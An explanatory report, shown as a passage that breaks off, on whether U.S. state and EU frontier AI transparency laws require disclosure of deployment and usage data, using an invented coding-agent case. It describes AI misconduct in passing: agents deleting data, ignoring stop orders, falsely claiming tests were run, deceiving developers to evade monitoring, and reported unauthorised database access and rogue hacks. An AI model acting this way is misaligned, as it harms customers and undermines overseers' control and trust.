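# Whether frontier AI transparency laws reach deployment and usage data

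## What are deployment and usage data, and which laws might reach them?

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish information about those models or file it with a government office. California enacted the first such law in the United States in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed their own. The European Union's AI Act, a much broader law that entered into force in August 2024, places similar duties on the makers of general-purpose models. The state laws aim to prevent catastrophic harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and most of their requirements concern what a model can do and what precautions its developer takes.

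Deployment and usage data describe what customers do with a model, as distinct from facts about the model itself. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can work out who uses it, for which tasks, with which tools, and how often a person checks the work before it takes effect, but people outside the company mostly cannot. A law can require developers to be transparent without requiring them to share this information, and whether it does depends on its definitions and dates.

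### Models, agents and the word "deploy"

The three state laws use nearly the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The resulting amendments aligned it with California's law, SB 53, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Illinois then adopted almost the same wording.

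California's SB 53, as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. A foundation model is one that learned from a broad data set, produces general output and adapts to many distinct tasks. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the extra training that turns a chat model into a better agent counts. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer, which has heavier duties, is one whose corporate group also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

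An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with tools, without a person approving each step. A coding agent, for example, reads a company's software, edits files, runs commands and looks at the results before deciding what to do next. Its user can often choose whether to approve each command or let it run. None of the three state laws defines "agent". Their definition of catastrophic risk comes closest, since it covers a cyberattack or a serious crime that a model commits with no meaningful human oversight. The European Union's amendment of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, does mention "Agentic AI", but in a list of technology codes for the bodies that certify products.

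In the state laws, deployment is the act of making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, not the period of use that the word ordinarily describes. Making a model available mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A company's own staff can therefore use a model for months before the company deploys it, and the laws address that separately as internal use. In EU law, a provider develops and supplies an AI system or model, and a deployer uses a system in their work. A bank that runs a coding agent is a deployer under EU law, while under California law the agent's developer deploys it.

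Deployment data are facts about where and in what form a developer has made a model available, including which products contain it, which tools it can use there and which limits apply. Usage data are records or statistics of what the model did after release, including who used it, for which tasks, with which tools and with how much human approval. They range from raw logs, which may contain a customer's private code, to a single percentage. Some developers have very little of either. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) for anyone to download has also deployed the model, but it has no log of what happens on other people's machines.

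### Why facts at release say little about later use

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a company sells a coding agent built on a frontier model it trained itself. In one quarter, customers run two million sessions with the agent. In 240,000 of them (12%), nobody approves its actions step by step. In one session, the agent deletes a customer's database.

Suppose the company published a transparency report on the day it released the model, as the state laws require. The report would list coding as an intended use and would be accurate, but it could not include the two million, the 12% or the deletion, because all three came later.

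The next report might not help, because the company must publish a new one only when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Each large developer explains in its own published framework how it decides what counts as substantial. Meanwhile, customers can greatly change how they use an agent without modifying the model, for example by connecting the agent to a live database, turning off approvals or giving it jobs that run overnight.

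Pre-release testing may also be too small in scale to catch such deletions. If they occur in one in two million sessions, a company that runs 1,000 test sessions has about a one-in-2,000 chance of seeing one. It would need roughly six million sessions for a 95% chance, and those sessions would have to resemble real customer use.

There is still a reasonable case for basing a law on facts about a model at release. If good tests show that a model cannot give expert help with a weapon, no pattern of use will draw that help out of it. This argument works for harms that depend on rare abilities, but it is much weaker for harms that require only ordinary competence. Any agent that can maintain a database can also delete one, so a test of ability will hardly separate a safe product from a dangerous one. The permissions customers grant, the approvals they skip and the number of sessions they run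 are much better ways to tell the two apart.

### Five kinds of information, and who receives them

Disclosure rules differ in who receives the information and when. The recipient may be the public, a regulator or nobody outside the company. The information may be due on the day of release, some days after an accident, or at regular intervals.

All three state laws require frontier developers of any size to publish a transparency report on their websites before or when they deploy a model. The report must include basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses.

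Risk assessments are a developer's judgements of how a model might contribute to a catastrophe and how well its safeguards work. Large frontier developers must include summaries of them in the same report, so the public receives them at the same time, except for anything the developer redacts to protect trade secrets or security. The full assessments mostly stay inside the company, though from 2028 in Illinois, an independent auditor hired by the developer will be able to see unredacted material. An assessment may well include a forecast of how people will use the model, but that can't replace data on how they actually use it.

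Legislators did have the period after release in mind when they required incident reports, which cover things that have already gone wrong. California's legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53 that incident reporting systems "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts of artificial intelligence". Developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office. California gives them 15 days from discovering an incident, and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from having good reason to believe one has occurred. Only a few kinds of serious event qualify. The state publishes a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated incidents, and the public cannot obtain the reports themselves through a public-records request.

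Even a complete set of incident reports would not give a regulator the number of sessions, which is needed to calculate how often incidents happen. In the invented case, suppose the agent deletes one database this quarter and two the next. If sessions rose from two million to eight million in the meantime, the rate of deletions halved even though the count doubled. The regulator would also need session counts broken down by how the agent was used. One deletion among the 240,000 sessions without step-by-step approval is a rate about seven times higher than one deletion among the other 1,760,000, though a single event is weak evidence for any rate.

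Accounts of internal use cover what a developer does with its own models inside the company, including unreleased ones. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large frontier developer must send a state office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from that use. The office receives these summaries in confidence, and they too are exempt from public-records requests. Usage reporting would need the same schedule, but these summaries concern risks that arise inside the company, so they would not cover customers' two million sessions. They also summarize risk assessments rather than record what the models did.

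That leaves continuing statistics on use, the counts and shares a company can compute from its own records each quarter. By default, nobody outside the company receives them. A developer may choose to publish some, and it then decides on the figures, the period and the definitions. The definitions matter because the 12% in the invented case could rise or fall a good deal depending on how the company classifies a session in which the user approved a plan at the start and then stepped away.

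None of the three state laws treats usage statistics as a separate category. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the three as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A provision could still reach usage statistics without naming them, for instance through an auditor's right to see documents, a regulator's power to ask questions or a duty to monitor a product after sale. The questions for each provision are therefore who, if anyone, would learn of the two million sessions, the 12% and the deleted database in the invented case, and when.

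### When each law applies

As of early December 2026, only some of these duties are in force.

| Law | Adopted | Duties begin | Later dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | January 2026 | State's yearly incident reports start from 1 January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; amendments signed 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | State's yearly reports start from 1 January 2028 |
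| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Published framework and yearly audit from 1 January 2028; first state report due by 1 January 2029 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2025 | Enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | In force 1 August 2024; dates amended July 2026 | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring | 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety law |

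SB 53 is the only state law that already binds developers. The New York Law Journal (2025) reported in December 2025 that it would take effect the following month. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the start date for New York's law. The state's financial regulator has opened registration for large frontier developers, who must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

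Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Skadden, point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Illinois act takes effect in January 2027 but that some obligations, including the audit, start a year later. The statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets the 2028 date for the published framework and the audit. It gives no later date for transparency reports or incident reports, so those duties appear to start when the act takes effect. In 2027, a large developer's transparency report must therefore summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require it to have. This will probably make little difference to developers that already publish a framework for California.

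The July 2026 amendment, part of a package that the EU calls the Digital Omnibus, moved some of the EU's dates and left others unchanged. The timetable stayed the same for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many distinct tasks and be built into many systems. Duties for providers of these models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine those providers a year later.

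An AI system is high-risk if it has a purpose that the Act lists as high-risk or serves as a safety part of a regulated product. The main requirements for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The delay affects post-market monitoring, in which providers collect and analyse data on a system's performance after sale. That duty applies to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

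Even then, the rules will not cover every high-risk system in use. A company that put a hiring tool on the market before December 2027 must follow them only if it significantly changes the tool's design afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

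## What does California's SB 53 make developers disclose about use?

SB 53 requires developers to produce four kinds of document. They must publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risk, and a transparency report for each model on their own websites. They must also send reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of risk from internal use, in confidence, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. None of the four has to include the number of customer sessions, a breakdown of customers' tasks, or how often people approve an agent's actions. New York and Illinois later copied most of the wording, with some changes, so similar limits now apply there.

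### The transparency report

Section 22757.12(c) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers of any size to publish a transparency report. The report must include the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use. Only the last two concern use, and both describe the developer's plans and rules. A company can meet the requirement on intended uses by naming coding and research. If it forbids customers to run the model unattended on live systems, it must publish the ban, but it need not publish how many customers ignore it. Terms it negotiates with a single customer probably stay private, since they do not apply generally.

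The risk summaries that large frontier developers must add also cover the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps the developers took under their frameworks. If a company judged the risk of an unsupervised cyberattack partly from how customers used its previous model, its summary might mention that usage data. But the company decides what goes into the summary, and no clause requires it to include the figures.

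A developer must publish another report only for a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. SB 53 lets each large developer define that phrase in its framework, so the company decides which changes require a new report. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so they don't have to explain how they decide.

Whatever test a company picks concerns changes to the model, so a change in how customers use the model does not count. A new tool or a longer limit on how long an agent may run is harder to classify. These features often sit in the software around the model, so a company could reasonably say that the model had not changed. If a model stays on sale unmodified for 18 months, the company has no duty to revise its transparency report during that time.

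One sentence of SB 53 addresses fuller disclosure, and under it a developer is "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practices. Because the sentence covers the disclosures "described in this subdivision", meaning the contents of the transparency report, it reads more naturally as encouraging better risk summaries than as encouraging developers to publish usage statistics. Developers are still free to publish those statistics.

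SB 53's rule against false statements only partly protects readers of any usage data that developers publish. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, and it bars large developers from misleading people about their compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that exaggerated the share of sessions under human supervision would break this rule only if the figure bore on catastrophic risk. Other laws against deception might still apply, because SB 53 leaves them in place.

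### The framework, and promises that bind

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten topics. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards the company applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and its internal governance. The topic closest to customers' use is how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A company that runs its models on its own servers would presumably describe how it monitors for them.

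Because a developer must comply with its own framework, a voluntary promise in it can become enforceable. If the framework committed the developer to publishing quarterly figures on unattended sessions, failing to publish them would be a violation, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The developer could withdraw the promise without anyone's permission, but it would have to publish the changed framework within 30 days and justify the change.

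Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the chapter sets no fine if they do not.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers must send Cal OES quarterly summaries of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that makes no assessment in a quarter may have nothing to send. The company's framework narrows this gap, because it must describe how the company assesses internal risk, and the company must follow that description.

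Cal OES restricts the quarterly summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Even so, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called the summaries unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain them.

SB 53 does not list what a summary must contain. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out this gap and propose a way to fill it. Under the heading of usage they would have developers report three things:

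- the kinds of task that staff give the models, such as coding or generating training data
- how long the models usually run without a person steering them, whether seconds, minutes, hours or days
- the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and the method of review

These are usage data in the full sense, including the measure of human approval that is missing for customers' agents. The proposal acknowledges that a company might refuse to disclose them because details of internal workflows could help competitors and admitting to high autonomy may attract scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues would limit public disclosures to high-level summaries and send the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. They accept that a regulator may still object to what a company discloses.

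A developer could include all three items in its California summary today. It could also send a page stating only that it assessed the risk and found it low, and that page would not clearly violate any clause.

### Critical safety incidents

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents, each only if a further condition is met.

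| Event | Condition that makes it reportable |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them | Death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results. The risk itself must be one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed type |
| Someone loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury results |
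| A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

Most agents work on files, accounts, messages and code. When they fail, people usually lose money, data, privacy or time, and nobody is hurt, so most agent failures fall outside the rows on weights and loss of control. The property route requires more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that paid $40 million in fraudulent invoices would have caused 4% of that.

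Besides being large enough, the damage must come from a model that gave expert-level help with a weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An honest mistake fits none of these categories, however much it costs. The damage must also arise from a single incident. If the same fault in an agent cost 5,000 customers $250,000 each over a year, the total would be $1.25 billion, but the losses would probably not count as one incident. If a faulty update caused them all in the same hour, they might. This is arguable because SB 53 does not define "incident".

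The deception clause is the only one that requires no actual harm, which makes it the most promising for agents. But it covers only models that deceive their developer. It would not cover an agent that told a customer it had run tests when it had not, even if it did so thousands of times a day.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, that models have gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They list getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's remaining tasks.

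A narrow definition has sensible arguments behind it. Cal OES handles emergencies, and too many minor reports could hide a serious one. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for the Assembly's floor vote, puts the office's running costs for the whole scheme at perhaps a few million dollars a year, which would not pay for reviewing every incident in which an agent broke something. Developers also need to know what they must report within 15 days.

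Legislators justified incident reporting partly as a way to monitor AI's effects after deployment, but the definition of a reportable incident is too narrow for that. A year without reports could mean that agents almost never failed, or that they failed constantly but caused only a few thousand dollars in damage each time.

Two other features limit what Cal OES learns. The 15-day reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, and SB 53 does not require developers to look for incidents among their customers beyond what their own frameworks say. A developer that lets people download its model's weights may never discover an incident. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES is required to review only the reports from developers.

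The form for reporting a critical safety incident must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. Only the last field concerns how the model was being used. The statute sets out only what the form must include, so the Office of Emergency Services could perhaps add other fields, such as how much of an AI agent's work a person had approved. Even then, the form would collect usage data on only a handful of serious incidents.

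### Autonomy in the definitions

SB 53 defines an artificial intelligence model as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate output. The phrase about autonomy helps define which technology the law covers, and it fits both a chatbot that only answers questions and an agent that works through the night. No later clause requires anyone to measure how autonomous a particular model is.

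Under SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, a model's cyberattack or crime counts only if there was "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A developer investigating a billion-dollar attack would therefore have to find out how closely anyone was supervising the model. That would give it information about use, but only about one event, after it happened. A large developer that assesses the risk in advance also has good reason to estimate how often customers run its agents unsupervised, since the risk depends on it. SB 53 does not require developers to make or disclose this estimate.

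The filter can even reduce what developers report. Suppose a user approved an agent's plan and left, and the agent then attacked another company's network. The developer could argue that approving the plan was meaningful oversight and that it therefore need not report the attack. The statute does not define "meaningful", and people commonly approve an agent's plan once and then let it work alone.

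### Who can see the documents

Developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Usage figures would be an obvious candidate for redaction because the number of sessions a company sells is close to a sales figure. SB 53 does not assign any office to check redactions.

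SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, exempts whistleblower reports, incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. Legislators explained in the act that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The clause allowing this does not mention internal-use summaries.

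From January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly incident report. The report does not include internal-use summaries either. Given how the law defines an incident, some editions may have few or no incidents to aggregate.

Whistleblowers are another possible source of information about use. SB 53 protects employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A report that customers were leaving agents unattended far more often than the company admitted would not clearly meet either test, although California's older whistleblower laws still apply.

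### Who could add a usage duty

The Department of Technology must review SB 53 by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must recommend updates to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, which determine which companies the law covers. Among other things, it must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company meets the definition. The review does not cover what those companies disclose, the meaning of "deploy" or the definition of a critical safety incident. The Legislature decides whether to adopt the recommendations.

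Under SB 53, Cal OES can make regulations only to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's, provided that the federal standard is at least as strict. Cities and counties also have little room to require usage data, because SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A city that wanted usage statistics would have to show that its rule was about something other than managing that risk.

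That leaves the Legislature, and the governor has begun to press for more. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported in September that Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered new safety rules amid alarm over rogue AI incidents. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), Newsom's order asked agencies for recommendations by 16 November on several subjects, including expanded incident reporting. On 18 November, the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

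Broader incident reporting would reveal more agent failures, but it would still produce only counts of failures. Moses notes that new California laws usually take effect the following January unless they pass with an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote.

### What the Assembly removed in 2025

SB 53 followed Newsom's 2024 veto of a stricter bill, SB 1047. He objected in part that SB 1047 took no account of whether a system was operating in a high-risk setting, making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what SB 53 left out of the earlier bill, including a mandatory shutdown capability, safety protocols before training and yearly independent audits. The list does not include a duty to report use.

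After the veto, the governor convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report went much further on usage data than SB 53 does. It called transparency about how models are deployed across the economy a "core prerequisite" for measuring their effects and finding where they cause harm. It also cited an index of 14 major developers' openness, in which they averaged 15% for disclosing their models' downstream impact, the lowest average of any area, and 31% for risk mitigation.

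The report suggested that companies that host models could publish periodic reports on adoption, based on the number of downloads, queries or users. It proposed hosts rather than developers because the developer of an open model often cannot see who uses it.

The bill did not adopt this suggestion. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) includes a letter from the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and its allies that lists four of the report's recommendations the bill carried out. These cover safety practices, testing before deployment, incident reports and whistleblowers, but not downstream impact. One likely reason is that the bill dealt with catastrophic risk, while the report proposed collecting adoption figures largely for economic policy. The proposal also concerned hosts, so it fit poorly in a law about developers.

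The transparency duties entered the bill in July 2025, after the Senate had passed an earlier version 37–0. Senator Scott Wiener announced them in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the expanded bill in an analysis dated 16 July, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Its second analysis, dated 11 September and also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists how legislators had since narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

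| Subject | Before the September amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from internal use | Developer publishes its assessments | Developer sends summaries to Cal OES in confidence |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if someone dies or suffers injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable after death, injury or damage to money or property | Reportable after death or injury |
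| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside a test | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Scale of a catastrophe | Over 100 people or $1 billion, in one incident, scheme or course of conduct | Over 50 people or $1 billion, in one incident |
| Crimes by a model | "Limited human intervention" | "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
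| Largest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The amendments did not all change the bill in the same direction. They lowered the number of casualties in the definition of catastrophe from 100 to 50, which widens the definition, and the July version does not include the line about intended uses in the transparency report.

The most direct loss for usage data was the clause on publishing internal-use assessments. It would have let outsiders compare what companies reported about the risks of using their own models internally, and notice when a company's account changed. The old wording on loss of control mattered more for customers' agents, because property damage is the most common harm agents cause. The phrase "course of conduct" might have let a regulator add up many small losses from the same cause. The audits would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols, so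 an auditor might have seen usage records where a protocol relied on them.

The bill's final version also dropped the Attorney General's power to issue regulations, but that power covered only the definition of a large developer. Even the earlier, stronger version did not require developers to publish statistics on what customers do with their models.

### The invented case under SB 53

The company that sells the coding agent is a large frontier developer, so every duty in SB 53 applies to it. But even a year later, nobody outside the company would have learned of the two million sessions or the 12% that ran without step-by-step approval, and the only outsider who knew about the deleted database would be the customer who lost it.

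The company has not modified the model since release, so it does not have to publish a new transparency report. If it uses the 12% to assess the risk that its next model will carry out unsupervised cyberattacks, it can leave the figure out of the published summary. If a draft included the figure, the company could try to redact it as a trade secret.

The deletion does not meet any part of the incident definition. Nobody touched the model's weights, nobody was hurt, and the agent did not deceive its developer. A $3 million loss to the customer would be far below the $1 billion threshold, and an accidental deletion is neither a cyberattack nor a theft. If the agent had ignored the customer's order to stop, the company would have to consider whether the agent had evaded its user's control, but the damage would still be far too small. The customer could file a report, but Cal OES would be free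 to set it aside.

Suppose next that the same agent deleted an internal database while working for the company's own engineers. The quarterly summary would mention the deletion only if the company's assessment treated it as evidence of catastrophic risk, and the public would not see the summary.

Under the July 2025 version, the customer's lost database might have counted as a loss of control that damaged property, depending on the meaning of "loss of control," which that version did not define either. If the loss counted, that version would have required the company to report the deletion to the Attorney General within 15 days of discovering it. The Attorney General would not have received the number of sessions, which is needed to judge whether one deletion was a high rate.

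## Do New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law go further?

Neither law requires developers to report how customers use their models, but each has a provision, absent from California's law, that could lead developers to share usage data outside the company. In New York, a state office may add reporting requirements by regulation. In Illinois, an independent auditor will check each large developer every year and may need the company's records.

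The rest of both acts follows SB 53 closely, down to the four kinds of critical safety incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's comparison, goes so far as to call the frameworks and transparency reports that New York and California require identical. These are the differences that could affect usage data:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
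| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one has occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that one has occurred |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Quarterly, or another reasonable schedule that the state office agrees to | Quarterly, or another reasonable schedule, apparently with the state agency's agreement |
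| State's yearly report | Incidents | Incidents, plus anything else the office considers relevant to frontier model safety | As in New York |
| Largest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As in New York |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Power to add reporting duties by regulation | None | Section 1429 | None |

Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15-day reporting deadline and a duty to report only once an incident had definitely occurred, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators negotiated a shorter deadline and an earlier trigger for reporting. New York will therefore learn of incidents sooner than California, but only the same few kinds.

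A developer needs the consent of New York's office to submit internal-use summaries less often than every three months, which gives the office a little leverage to ask for fuller summaries. The office may also pass the summaries to other government bodies, which California's clause on sharing does not mention. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, argues that an existing platform for financial regulators could carry confidential safety reports between states. This would let more officials see the summaries, but not the public.

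Legislators also changed a few words of the framework requirement. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois ask how the developer "approaches" it. A company must comply with the framework it writes, so a more detailed description of how it monitors customers' agents would give the Attorney General more to enforce.

### New York's disclosure statement

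Section 1428 of the amended RAISE Act, in the text from the New York State Senate (2026), bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The developer files the statement with DIGIT, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, and pays a share of the office's costs. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported in September that registration would begin in November. DIGIT opened its portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

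Under section 1428, the statement "shall contain all the information required by the office". The next subdivision requires it to identify the company's names, addresses and main owners, along with three people who will answer official inquiries.

Someone who wanted usage data could argue that the list is only a minimum. Courts generally try to give every phrase in a statute some effect, and the earlier phrase would add nothing if the list were complete. On that reading, the office could use the form to ask how many agent sessions a company sold and how many ran without approval.

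Two features of the section count against this reading. A developer must renew the statement every two years, when ownership of the model changes, or whenever the information in it changes materially. That rule makes sense for an address or a list of shareholders, but a count of sessions changes every minute, so companies would have to refile constantly. Section 1429 also has an express clause on additional reporting requirements, which the office would hardly need if it could already demand any information through the registration form.

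The penalties are another reason a court would probably doubt that legislators meant to let an office demand any fact it chose, in a section that otherwise deals with names and fees. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. But a developer without a current statement may not lawfully operate its model in New York at all.

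The narrower reading is therefore better, but under it the office could still plausibly ask which frontier models a company offers in New York and in which products. This is deployment data that changes rarely enough for the renewal rule, and it would help the office work out which companies it regulates.

### New York's power to add reporting requirements

Section 1429 is more promising. It authorizes the office to adopt rules to implement the Act, and the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" to the extent that it determines they will facilitate safety and transparency, consistent with the Act's purpose. The examples given are information after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office. Because of a stray comma, the first two may be a single example about plans for sharing information after an incident.

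On the broad reading, the office could require quarterly statistics on agents. The word "additional" must mean something beyond the reports already in the Act, and the examples follow the phrase "including but not limited to". The office itself decides whether a requirement would help, and it may also require the figures to be published. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the department's rulemaking authority "broad".

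The Act's findings support this view. Like California's, they describe incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's effects after deployment, and they call mandatory, standardized and objective disclosures necessary to inform the government and the public. The definition of catastrophic risk also supports it, because it depends partly on whether anyone is supervising the model. An office judging that risk therefore has reason to ask how often agents run unsupervised.

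A developer resisting such a rule would first argue that it falls outside the Act's "underlying purpose", because every reporting duty in the Act concerns catastrophic risk and most of what customers do with agents does not. The examples in section 1429 also all concern incidents and frameworks, and courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific examples beside it. The developer might add that the office may only "consider" new requirements, but this argument is weak because an office needs no statutory permission to consider something, and the section is titled "Rulemaking authority".

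The Act's history could help either side. In her signing memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, Hochul complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". It would be odd for the rewrite that answered her complaint to give an office unlimited power to impose obligations. But she agreed to section 1429 in the same deal, and the sponsors promoted the office's power to issue regulations as a gain over California, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

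New York courts also limit agencies' power to make policy on their own. In the leading case, Boreali v. Axelrod (1987), the state's highest court struck down smoking restrictions that a health council had adopted after legislators repeatedly failed to agree on any. A developer could argue that DIGIT was likewise settling a question legislators had left alone. DIGIT would answer that section 1429 expressly authorizes new reporting requirements, whereas the health council had relied on a very general public health power.

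The most likely result lies between the two readings and depends on what the office asks for. A rule requiring developers to report the number of unattended sessions in which an agent could reach other people's networks would have a clear link to catastrophic risk, but one requiring a breakdown of all customers' tasks for labour-market research would not. The safest rule would use the first example in section 1429 and require a developer to supply usage figures after a critical safety incident, such as how many similar sessions had run without harm. The office could then estimate how often such sessions cause harm, which it can't do from incident reports alone, but only for the rare events that qualify.

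A usage rule would raise two further problems that the Act does not settle. First, the Act's exemption from public-records requests covers only incident reports, internal-use reports and reports that the office passes to other agencies, so other usage filings would depend on the state's general protection for trade secrets. Second, the Act's right to redact applies to the frameworks and transparency reports that developers must publish under section 1421. The office would have to write its own redaction rules for figures that it made developers publish under section 1429.

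Enforcement would be simpler, because the Attorney General can seek penalties when a large developer fails to transmit or publish a document required under the Act, which would presumably include documents required by a valid rule. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, EconoTimes reported. It is unclear whether the office has proposed any rule under section 1429.

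### Agents in the bill of June 2025

New York's legislature had originally passed a bill with a much wider duty to report incidents. Both houses approved it on 12 June 2025, according to Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required large developers to disclose every "safety incident" within 72 hours. Besides actual catastrophes, the term covered four kinds of event:

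- a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user"
- theft, misuse, accidental release or escape of a model's weights
- critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of a frontier model

The first item did cover an agent that acted on its own initiative, but all four items applied only if the event provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a weapon or through a model's unsupervised crimes. The event itself did not have to hurt anyone.

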